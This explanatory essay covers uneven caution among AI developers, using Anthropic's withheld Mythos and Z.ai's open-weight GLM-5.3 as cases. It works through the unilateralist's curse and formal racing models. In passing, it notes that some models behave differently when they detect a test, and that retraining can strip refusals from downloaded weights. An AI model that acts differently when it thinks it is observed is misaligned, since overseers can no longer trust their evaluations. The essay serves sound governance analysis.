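# Uneven Caution Among the Groups That Build Large AI Models

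## What uneven caution means and who builds large models

Large AI models are computer programs that learn from huge collections of text, code or other data. A single model can write software, answer chemistry questions or search a computer system for security flaws. Companies build most of these models, but universities, state-backed institutes and volunteer collectives also build them. No single set of rules binds all these groups, so each largely decides for itself how carefully to test its model and who can use it.

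Two cases from 2026 show how much those decisions can differ. In April the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them with almost no human help. Anthropic chose not to release it generally. Instead, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to eleven partners, including Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. By Z.ai's own tests, it matched a later version of Mythos at finding flaws but was much worse at turning them into attacks. Baptista and Chen noted in Reuters that nobody had independently verified the results. Z.ai held the model back for about two weeks to test it and strengthen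 its protections, then published it for anyone to download. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported a post in which Z.ai admitted that it could not control how people modified or used the model after publication.

The *caution gap* is the difference between groups in how carefully they test, guard, secure or withhold models of similar capability. The definition specifies similar capability because the need for caution depends on what a model can do. A student group that publishes a weak model untested has done nothing very alarming. Caution becomes important when a model has a *dangerous capability*, meaning an ability that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems unaided.

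The gap is also a matter of degree. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters that he knew of no earlier Chinese laboratory that had publicly delayed releasing open weights for safety reasons, so Z.ai was stricter than its Chinese peers, though laxer than Anthropic. More caution is also not always better. Axios reported that Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, used an earlier Z.ai model to investigate a break-in in the summer of 2026 because the guardrails on US models blocked the work.

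### Who builds them, and with what

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to an estimate in the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 30 countries and international bodies helped guide. That cost has pushed universities out of the group that builds leading models. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia.

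The richest companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access. Every request passes through those servers, so the company can filter requests, ban users, or fix a fault for everyone at once. These companies can also pay for specialist testers and serious computer security, though even their security has limits.

Other companies publish *open-weight models*. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an answer. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware and alter it, and the developer cannot take the weights back. The Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are prominent among these publishers. They have enough computing power to follow the leaders closely. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that the best open-weight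 model of June 2026 was four to seven months behind the leaders on cyber tasks. Some companies release both open and closed models. OpenAI's best models are closed, but it released two open-weight models in August 2025.

Some large models come from state-backed institutes, such as the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which publishes the Falcon models. These institutes draw on public money and may also get help that a private firm cannot buy. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI companies lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments hold. An institute close to its government might receive some of it.

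University laboratories work on a much smaller scale. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic could use about four GPUs (the processors on which models train) at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. This appears to be the survey in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), which reached 50 researchers at 35 institutions by word of mouth and social media. If so, the figures are only a rough guide. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, describes similar limits, with laboratory members sharing a few machines, applying for hours on a campus or national supercomputer, and waiting in the queue. A group in this position can fine-tune a small model, which means training an existing one a little further on new data, but it cannot build a rival to Mythos.

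Open collectives have to borrow computing power. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open projects, reports that the BigScience workshop was invited to train its BLOOM model on Jean Zay, a French public computing cluster, and that Poland's SpeakLeash Foundation used the Cyfronet supercomputing centre for its Bielik models. Such loans make a training run possible but probably don't provide a permanent team to monitor how people use the model afterwards. Few groups of any kind publish how many people they employ on safety, so differences in computing power are better documented than differences in safety staffing.

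### Five decisions inside each group

Caution in any of these groups consists of a few decisions, and a group can be strict about one and lax about another.

The earliest choice is what to train on. A developer can remove material on, say, weapons from the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can be ten times as effective against later malicious retraining as defences that a developer adds at the end. Filtering is less suited to hacking. Anthropic attributes the hacking skill of Mythos Preview to its general strength in coding and reasoning, and a company that hopes to sell a coding assistant will not filter out code. A developer can still choose how much to train a model specifically for hacking. Axios reported that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, whereas Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes a cyber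 capability that "developed faster than we expected" as training grew. Both may be true, since a company can train for a skill and get more of it than it planned.

Developers also decide what to test for. They run standard sets of tasks to measure dangerous capabilities, and they hire "red teams" to play the attacker and look for ways to make the model do harm. A clean result is weak evidence of safety, especially when the testers had little time or limited access, and some models now behave differently when they detect a test. But a group that runs no tests may release a model without knowing what it can do.

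Many of the larger companies publish a *frontier safety framework*, a policy on which capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find one. The commitments are usually conditional. For example, if a model can meaningfully help a novice to make a biological weapon, the company will tighten its security and restrict use. A company may act before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out such help, according to the second interim update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). At least twelve companies had frameworks by the end of that year. Most cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and autonomous behaviour, but their thresholds are quite different.

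Then the group must decide which safeguards to add. A *safeguard* is any measure that stops people from using a dangerous capability to cause harm. The term covers filtering training data and protecting the weights, but the most familiar safeguards are applied to a finished model. They include training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting who may use it. These safeguards can be separated from the model itself, as Anthropic showed in June 2026 when it released one model in two forms. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the public version, Fable 5, passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to a different model, while Mythos lacks some of those guardrails and is available only to vetted organisations.

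When a developer releases a model's weights, users can separate the model from its safeguards. Z.ai said that it screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and trains it to reject malicious tasks. But the screening and monitoring happen on Z.ai's service, so they don't cover people who download the weights and run the model themselves. The trained refusal remains in the downloaded model, but further training can remove it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, concluded that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". They work for Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason to look for independent tests before fully accepting their judgement.

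A group that intends to withhold a model must also protect it from theft. Some developers promise to protect their weights against criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while others have made no public promise. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed theft of weights up to December 2025, but they cite research indicating that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. They expect some of the fixes, such as securing the hardware supply chain, to take years. Even a developer that plans to publish its weights needs this protection until it does. Z.ai's two weeks of extra testing, for example, would have achieved little if someone had stolen the model early in that period.

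The remaining decision is whether to release the model, and to whom. There are many stages between a model that no outsider can use and one released with its weights, data and code and no restrictions on use. Anthropic offers Mythos through *managed access*, giving the model only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. In October 2026 it widened the scheme to three tiers of security professionals. Z.ai also ran a tiered programme, but only briefly. In *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the education company DeepLearning.AI contrasted Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require. A developer can reverse a closed release but not an open one. Hosting sites can delete their copies of an open model, which will put off casual users, but they cannot delete the copies on other people's machines. The GLM-5.3 page on Hugging Face recorded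 about 410,000 downloads in one month.

### Values, estimates and resources

People often say that developers have "different standards", and the phrase runs together at least three situations.

Two groups may agree about the danger but want different things. Z.ai argued that advanced tools for cyber defence should belong to open-source programmers and small security teams as well as to the clients of a few closed companies. Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. More test results would not settle this disagreement, because it is about who should hold power over the technology and how much risk is worth taking for wide access. When values differ, the remedies are negotiation, norms that both sides can accept, or law.

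Alternatively, two groups may want the same outcome but expect different consequences. Anthropic warned in April that the fallout from the spread of Mythos-like capabilities could be severe. Some months later, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos's weights had become public in April, with more attacks but no change in kind. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert (2026) revisited the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and largely stood by it, though he admitted to being nervous and doubted that "fine" was the right word. People who disagree over estimates ought to be able to revise their views in light of events, as he did. Joint testing, shared results and prompt reporting of incidents would narrow this kind of disagreement but do little to resolve a difference in values.

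A group may instead share the aims and estimates of its more careful peers but lack the means to act on them. A laboratory with four GPUs and no security staff cannot run the tests that Anthropic runs, whatever it believes. Urging such a laboratory to be more careful is useless, and a legal duty it cannot afford to meet would stop its work. The laboratory needs money, shared testing facilities, or somebody else to host the risky part of the work.

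Outsiders can see only what a developer does, and the same action can have any of these causes. Z.ai's delay suggests that it took the danger seriously. Its decision to publish anyway fits its stated belief in openness, but also fits a lower estimate of the harm or a commercial motive, since open weights are how it wins customers. If its safeguards were weak, the reason could be indifference or limited skill. A government that misjudges the cause will apply the wrong remedy.

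### The claim in two parts

The worry about uneven caution rests on two separate claims, and either could be true without the other.

One claim is that dangerous capabilities surface in less careful settings. The strong version is that they appear there *first*. The cyber case does not support this, since Mythos came from a company with an elaborate safety framework. The strong version is also doubtful in general, because new capabilities tend to come from the most expensive models, and the companies that can afford those have mostly published frameworks. It is more plausible where a capability is cheap to build, or where a group does not test and so does not notice what it has made. The weak version is that a capability guarded by a careful group soon *reappears* at a group that guards it less. GLM-5.3 is a fair example, and Anthropic had predicted something similar. SC Media's *More Mythos-like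 models are coming* reported that the company expected many others to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months.

The other claim is that one careless group can undo the care of the rest. The argument is that an attacker needs only one source and open weights cannot be recalled, so the least careful release sets the level of protection for everyone. The idea predates Mythos. OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and released it that November. By then, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, others had built alternatives. The harms that OpenAI feared had not appeared either. A careless release may also make more careful groups less strict. Some developers assess a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing models, and on that measure every open release makes the next one look safer. Bengio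 and colleagues warn that these small increases can add up to a large one.

But "undo" may be too strong a word. Anthropic expected other developers to gain the capability eventually and wanted time before they did. By its own account, its partners used the months before GLM-5.3 to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The flaws they repaired in that time stay repaired, whoever publishes a model later. How much of the careful group's work survives therefore depends on how long the delay lasts and what defenders do with it.

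## Why the least careful group can decide for all: the unilateralist's curse

The claim that one careless group can undo the care of the rest has a formal version that doesn't require anybody to be greedy or malicious. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered several well-meaning parties who can each take the same step alone and who each judge for themselves whether it is wise. They concluded that somebody will take the step more often than is best, and called this tendency the *unilateralist's curse*.

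One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done this in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin did, expecting little harm, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. Once he had acted, it made no difference that everyone else had held back.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument assumes several parties, any one of which can take a step without the others' consent. Even if nine parties refuse, a tenth can still go ahead. Publishing a model's weights is such a step, and it is irreversible. Reversible steps also produce the curse, in a milder form, because someone still has to notice the mistake and do the work of undoing it.

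Bostrom and colleagues then assume that every party wants the common good and that the value of the step does not depend on who takes it. These assumptions rule out the usual explanations for a bad decision, such as profit at other people's expense, so only error can cause one. The step has a true value, which may be negative, and each party's estimate equals that value plus a random error. The errors are independent and as likely to lower an estimate as to raise it, so no party is biased towards acting.

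A developer deciding whether to release a model has to estimate how many people would use it for harm, how quickly defenders would respond, and how much good it would do. There is reason to think the errors in these estimates are large. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), restricting an open release requires more confidence in evaluations than existing methods provide.

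The last premise is that each party acts on its own estimate and goes ahead whenever it is above zero. The party with the highest estimate then decides for everyone, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Auction theorists call the same effect the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, and so pays too much.

The paper models this mathematically. *V* is the true value of the step, and the parties' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If *V* is −1, a single party wrongly judges the step worthwhile about 16% of the time. With four parties, the chance that at least one does so is almost exactly 50%. The same formula gives 58% for five parties and 82% for ten. If *V* is +1, the chance that all five parties wrongly hold back is only about one in 10,000. The result is lopsided even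 though the errors are symmetrical, because any one party can take a bad step, but a good step is missed only if every party wrongly holds back.

The curse is weaker when the step is obviously very harmful. If the step's value is −2, at least one of five parties takes it only 11% of the time. The curse matters most for steps that are harmful but not obviously so, which fairly describes many disputed model releases.

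The opposite bias arises when any party can *block* a step, because the most pessimistic one then decides. Five parties with vetoes would stop a step worth +1 in 58% of cases. Bostrom and colleagues cite the veto in the UN Security Council as an example. Giving every developer a veto over releases would therefore replace a bias toward release with a bias against it.

### The arithmetic for unequal groups

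The model above makes every party equally fallible, while the worry about uneven caution is precisely that some groups are much more likely to err than others. A simpler formula allows for this. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that group *i* wrongly releases a harmful model, so that the group holds back with probability 1 − *p*ᵢ. If the groups err independently, the probability that all of them hold back is the product of these terms. The probability that at least one releases is what remains:

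*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Suppose each group has a 10% chance of error. The chance that at least one group errs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, for five groups and 65% for ten. Very careful groups can have the same problem if there are enough of them. Lewis (2018) raised this worry about biology in *Horsepox synthesis*, asking what follows if one scientist in 100 pursues research that should be left alone. If each of 100 scientists had only a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 63%.

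In a hypothetical uneven case, nine groups each have a 1% chance of wrongly releasing a harmful model, and a tenth has a 30% chance. *P* is then 1 − 0.99⁹ × 0.70, or 36%. Eliminating the risk from all nine careful groups would lower *P* by only six percentage points, to 30%, while reducing the tenth group's chance to 1% would lower it by about 26 points, to just under 10%.

The gap between 1% and 30% can come from larger errors in judgment, without recklessness. In the paper's bell-curve model, with a true value of −1, those two probabilities arise if the careless group's typical error is between four and five times as large as a careful group's. A developer that runs few tests might well make errors that large while sincerely believing its model is safe.

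So effort should go first to the group most likely to err, if a given improvement is about equally hard to make everywhere. Often it isn't, because a careful company can change its own procedures tomorrow but has no authority over a rival in another country. It can still share its tests and safeguards, which may lower the rival's chance of error, or protect its weights from theft so that fewer groups have the capability. If the tenth group in the example could not build or obtain the model, *P* would be about 9%.

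The formula also counts releases but doesn't measure how much harm each one does. A 1% chance of error at a company with the world's strongest model may matter more than a 30% chance at a company whose model is two years behind. The case for focusing on the least careful group is strongest when that group's model is about as capable as the others.

The most doubtful assumption in the calculation is that the groups err independently. Developers use many of the same public tests and read the same research, so their mistakes probably overlap. If ten groups, each with a 10% chance of error, always erred about the same models, *P* would be 10% instead of 65%. Partial overlap puts *P* between those figures. Suppose a flaw in a shared test misleads all ten groups 5% of the time, and they otherwise err independently, with each group's total chance of error still at 10%. *P* is then 45%.

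However the groups' errors are correlated, *P* is at least the largest single *p*ᵢ and at most the sum of all the *p*ᵢ. For ten equal groups at 10%, those limits are 10% and 100%, so *P* depends almost entirely on how the errors are correlated. For the uneven example, the limits are 30% and 39%, so the careless group's 30% accounts for most of *P* even if the errors are far from independent.

But correlated errors also make agreement among developers weaker evidence of safety. Ten developers that call a model safe after running the same flawed test provide hardly more evidence than one.

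*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the time until a capability becomes available. It treats each way of obtaining the capability, such as theft, independent development or a competitor's release, as a separate channel that opens at random at a constant average rate. The capability becomes available when the first channel opens, and the rates add. If each of ten groups would release a capability after ten years on average, the first release would come after one year on average. The model also assumes independence and rules out common shocks, such as a published technique that speeds up every developer at once.

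### The principle of conformity and three ways to follow it

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*. Under this principle, a party acting for the common good that could take or block a step alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to remove the group's overall bias. The principle does not require anyone to adopt the majority's beliefs. The paper describes three ways to put it into practice.

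The parties can talk before anyone acts. If five of them pool their estimates and follow the average, the chance of taking a step worth −1 falls from 58% to about 1%. But the parties may not know of one another, and talking can be dangerous. A developer that explained exactly how its model had learned to attack software might help a rival build a model that can do the same. People also keep disagreeing after hearing all the same evidence.

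A party that cannot consult the others can discount its own estimate. It should ask what the step is probably worth *given that its own estimate is the highest*, since that is when its decision matters. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best cut-off for a case in which true values also follow a bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. With two parties, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. Raising the cut-off from 0 to 1 with four parties reduces the chance that someone takes a step worth −1 from 50% to 9%, but it increases the chance that nobody takes a step worth +1 from almost nothing to 6%. Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could often apply this method, which requires them to guess how many other parties there are and express the stakes as a single number.

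The parties can also keep their own opinions but defer to the group on whether to act, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule can work. If only the tallest person may decide, the chance of taking a step worth −1 stays at 16% however many people are involved. The paper instead suggests following existing laws or customs where these would remove the bias, and otherwise holding a majority vote and accepting the result. Among five parties, a vote cuts the chance of the harmful step to 3%. Where no vote is possible, a party can imagine one and act only if it expects a majority to approve.

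A large group of American microbiologists managed something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced broadly agreed guidelines for resuming the work.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, found no commonly adopted standard that developers could defer to when deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. National law helps only within a country's borders, and as Bostrom and colleagues observe, it can recreate the problem between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of a step is the most likely to permit it.

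The result of even an imaginary vote depends on who votes. A company about to publish a model like GLM-5.3 would get a different answer from developers that keep their best models closed than from those that routinely publish weights. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that a group that judged a technology too dangerous to develop never gains the ability to release it, so a vote among those who have that ability leans towards release. The vote could be extended to everyone the step would affect. *Democratising AI* (2023) supports a wider say on similar grounds, arguing that companies have too much freedom to decide which risks are acceptable. But outsiders may lack the information they need, and the developer may be unable to supply it safely. Bostrom and colleagues leave open the question of who should vote.

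### Would rational groups avoid the curse?

The parties in the basic model are naive, since they act on their own estimates and never consider what the others' inaction might mean. An online essay, *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, argues that people often forget this in informal discussion. The essay accepts the paper's formal result but denies that it applies to agents who are both altruistic and rational.

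Suppose five scientists must each decide whether to publish a hazardous finding. Publication is equally likely to be good or bad, and each scientist's private impression is right three times in four. If one scientist has a favourable impression, her choice matters only if the other four stay silent. If they are all following their impressions, their silence means four unfavourable impressions against her one. The probability that publication is good is then only 1 in 28, so she ought to stay silent too.

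But the others can reason in the same way. If everybody stays silent whatever their impression, she learns nothing from their silence and must again rely on her own impression. They can avoid this problem if each scientist with a favourable impression publishes with some probability between zero and one. For 15 scientists of this accuracy who are equally concerned about both kinds of mistake, that probability is about 15%.

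The improvement is modest. Fifteen naive scientists would publish a harmful finding 99% of the time, compared with about 43% for fifteen rational ones, who would also suppress a good finding in about 18% of cases. A majority vote would go wrong in about 2% of cases. The essay calls the rational agents "still rather lousy" and recommends collaboration. It also cites some evidence that people make this kind of correction. In jury experiments, Guarnaschelli and colleagues found that individuals take account of when their vote matters, and Hendricks and colleagues found that firms in federal auctions largely avoided the winner's curse.

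Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that if identical parties who cannot communicate adopt the best strategy they can all share, none of them can improve the outcome by departing from it alone. A well-meaning party would therefore have no reason to abandon such caution on its own. The proof assumes that all the parties have the same preferences and are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence.

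That assumption fails when caution is uneven, because the correction works only among parties that make it. If nine developers allowed perfectly for the curse and the tenth followed its first impression, the nine would be like the perfect groups in the earlier example, and the chance of a wrongful release would still be 30%. Rational developers can avoid disaster even as their number grows, but that offers little reassurance about the least careful group.

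### Has acting alone mostly done good?

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) raised a different objection, accepting the mathematics but doubting its importance because society often has other protections. For example, many cities could afford to spray sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, but nobody expects a city to do so over the world's objections, because countries are used to negotiating such things. Similarly, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on to the next stage of development even if her rivals would not, because later trials exist to catch the dangers.

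Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for small risks of extreme harm, for poorly regulated activities and for new technologies, and he named future AI as a case of all three. In his drug example, a researcher's mistake is less dangerous because other people will check the molecule before any patient takes it. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can use the model without any further check.

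History is a more awkward problem for the principle of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues themselves conceded that it is not clear that following the principle in the past would have made things better. Mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress, often against the wishes of most of their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of US policy in Vietnam, although most of the colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. If he had imagined a vote among those colleagues and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

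Another online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, develops the concession into a case against the principle. It adds Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Stanislav Petrov to the list of people who were right to act alone. It argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back, and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress further. Where caution is necessary, as with weapons, the essay holds that the dangers are already widely understood, so people should argue for caution by pointing to the specific harm.

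Bostrom and colleagues replied that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse helped them by counteracting that deference. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) were franker about the difficulty in an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*. They admitted that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this embarrassing. They suggested that humanity might in effect have made one long bet on science and been lucky. They also warned that correcting one bias while leaving the opposite one in place could make matters worse.

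Many of the heroic examples are poor tests of the model, however. Tubman and Schindler defied people with monstrous aims, whereas the model describes well-meaning colleagues who differ in their estimates of the same good. One reader of the second essay made a similar point about Galileo, whose opponents had different values, and about the Pentagon Papers, which exposed the conduct of some of the people who wanted them kept secret. Petrov, a Soviet officer, helped to *prevent* an irreversible act by treating a warning of incoming US missiles as a false alarm.

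Other readers argued that modern technology can do damage on a scale that older inventions could not, and one reader replied that every age has thought this about itself. The historical record seems a good reason not to discourage independent thought or ordinary innovation. It is a weaker guide to whether to publish the weights of a model with a dangerous capability, because past generations could usually recover from their mistakes.

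### Do AI developers fit the model?

The unilateralist's curse assumes shared altruism, which fits AI developers badly. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained that self-interest on all sides had largely taken over the debate about open models. The 2013 working paper noted in a footnote that a self-interested party can go wrong because its interests differ from the common good, or because it overestimates what it stands to gain. Competition can also lead a developer to release a model that it correctly judges to be harmful, as Tan (2025) shows with a model of a race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

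The formula for unequal groups still holds, because *p*ᵢ is the probability of a harmful release whatever the reason for it. Self-interest probably raises some of those probabilities. It also changes the remedy, because sharing test results can correct an honest mistake but gives no new information to a company that already knows a release is harmful and expects to profit from it.

The assumption of a single true value is harder to defend. Developers can differ in values as well as in estimates, and *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) observed that people who regard openness as a fundamental value may reject restrictions on principle. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026, likened open weights to the open-source software that supports most of the internet. According to the programmer Simon Willison, its signers included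 Amazon, the Linux Foundation and later OpenAI. The letter argued that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Somebody who accepts this would see no error in many releases that Anthropic would count as errors. *P* therefore has no single value, because it depends on who judges which releases are harmful.

The 2013 paper raised a concern similar to the letter's about concentration. It warned that conformity could help groups that are already powerful to coordinate, and gave the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, which society would rather see break up. An agreement among a few large AI companies to withhold their models might reduce the danger of misuse but increase the companies' control over the technology. Including people outside the companies in the vote would partly address this objection.

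It also matters who releases a model, although the paper assumes otherwise. A developer that has filtered weapons material out of its training data releases a less dangerous model than one that has not, even if the two models write software equally well. The group most likely to release wrongly is probably also the group whose release does the most damage. The simple formula counts only releases, so it understates the importance of the least careful group.

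Finally, AI developers can watch one another, whereas in the basic model each party decides without knowing what the others have decided. A rival that has published nothing may have judged the step too dangerous or may be unable to take it, so a public refusal is much more informative than silence. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and declined to release it generally, every other developer learned that one well-informed company considered the risk too great. A group that shared Anthropic's aims should have lowered its own estimate of the value of releasing something similar.

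Observing other groups can also make a release more likely. Rivals learn from an announcement that the capability is achievable, and some will set out to reproduce it, as others did with GPT-2, which increases the number of groups able to act. Once one group has published, developers that judge a release by its marginal risk become more likely to follow. The formula uses a fixed probability for each group, but in practice a careless release by one group can raise the probabilities of the others, including some that would have held back if nobody had gone first.

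## Racing between developers: formal models and experiments with players

A company may judge a danger correctly and want three more months of testing, but still fear that a rival will overtake it in that time. Researchers study this pressure with formal models, in which each player chooses its best action given what the others do, and with experiments that pay people to play a similar game.

### Racing to the Precipice

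*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does no harm, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

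A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. With an enmity of 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and all of them choose full safety. With an enmity of 1, a team regards a rival's safe victory as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*, and that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The model then has an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. With *n* teams, each chooses the safety level

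*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*)

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Yet if all five chose full safety, each would keep its one-in-five chance of winning and the risk would disappear. Halving the enmity would double the safety level. The danger is also greater when *μ* is small, because the teams are then so close in skill that cutting corners decides the race.

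More surprisingly, teams can become less cautious when they all know each other's capability. Suppose the leading team is ahead by a margin *d*. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up must lower its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. This is worthwhile if *s* − *d* is more than (1 − *e*) × *s*, the runner-up's payoff if the leader wins. The leader therefore cannot choose a safety level above *d*/*e* without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, so it must be less cautious when its rival is closer. With *μ* and *e* at 1, the average lead between two teams is a third, so average safety is 33%, compared with 50% when they know nothing. For five teams, average safety is 17% with this information and 20% without it.

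### When two firms would both slow down

Each team in that model chooses once and cannot respond to what the others do, but real developers can watch one another and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which asks when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. They wrote it after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety work could catch up.

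Two firms each choose how fast their capabilities grow, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or of society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster cannot happen while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, at a rate called the hazard, which may increase as that firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's.

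In the *racing* pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the *pacing* pattern, a firm that is behind goes at full speed, while the leader decides when to stop and wait for it. Once the firms are level, if they are not too far above the threshold, they wait for safety to catch up and then advance along with it.

Which patterns can last depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make endless racing worth as much as it is under the actual, changing hazard. If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing together, pacing cannot last because each firm prefers to take the risk. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, endless racing cannot last because even a firm whose rival never slows would gain by slowing for a while. Between those values, either pattern can last.

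In the middle range, a firm that would prefer to be careful may still race. In one of the paper's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety advances at half speed, so the range runs from 0.5 to 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which falls within that range. With the paper's discount rate of 3, permanent pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm per unit of its initial profit, and endless racing is worth 0.34. But a leader that slows down while its rival races on gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing too. Both firms would prefer that both pace, but neither gains by slowing down if it expects the other to keep racing.

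The two firms in the paper agree about the hazard, but the paper's cut-offs also suggest what might happen if they disagreed. Suppose one firm believed the hazard was 0.9 and the other believed it was 0.4. The less worried firm would race whatever its rival did, because 0.4 is below the range in which pacing can last. The more worried firm would then do best to race too, because 0.9 is not high enough to justify slowing down alone. It would become less careful without changing its mind about the danger. Better shared evidence might help if it persuaded the less worried firm that the hazard was higher.

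Fudenberg and Koh found that faster safety progress, higher risk and more patient firms all favour pacing. If capability is already far above the safety threshold, however, the leader may race forever, because during a long pause it would give up growth while still facing the risk from capabilities that already exist. Restraint is therefore easier to arrange before the gap has grown large.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. When rivals see a new capability only after a delay, a firm can race undetected and build a lasting lead before they respond. If the effective hazard is in the middle range, and the hazard itself never rises above that range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, the paper's formula gives a limit of about 0.61 units of time, where one unit is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability.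 The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the delay.

This seems to contradict the earlier finding that information makes a race more dangerous, but the two models allow different responses to information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that learns a rival's position can only use that to decide how much safety to give up, whereas a firm in the newer model can see that its rival has slowed down and slow down too. Transparency is therefore more likely to help when developers can see one another's conduct and still have time to react than when the race is nearly over.

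The newer model has only two firms, and neither can speed up safety research. The only harm it includes from a disaster is lost profit. The paper acknowledges that firms would find it easier to slow down if they cared about the wider harm.

### The Saviour's Trap

Tan reached a much bleaker conclusion by assuming that if one developer holds back, the other will deploy its system anyway. The first to deploy pays a cost and wins a prize if the system is safe. If it is unsafe, both developers suffer the same catastrophic loss.

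For example, let the cost be 1, the prize 3, the loss 20 and the chance of a safe system 80%. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 20 − 1, or −2.6. Letting the rival deploy is worth −0.2 × 20, or −4, so deploying first is better by 1.4. If the loss doubles to 40, the figures become −6.6 and −8, and the difference is still 1.4. The loss cancels out because a developer suffers it no matter who deploys.

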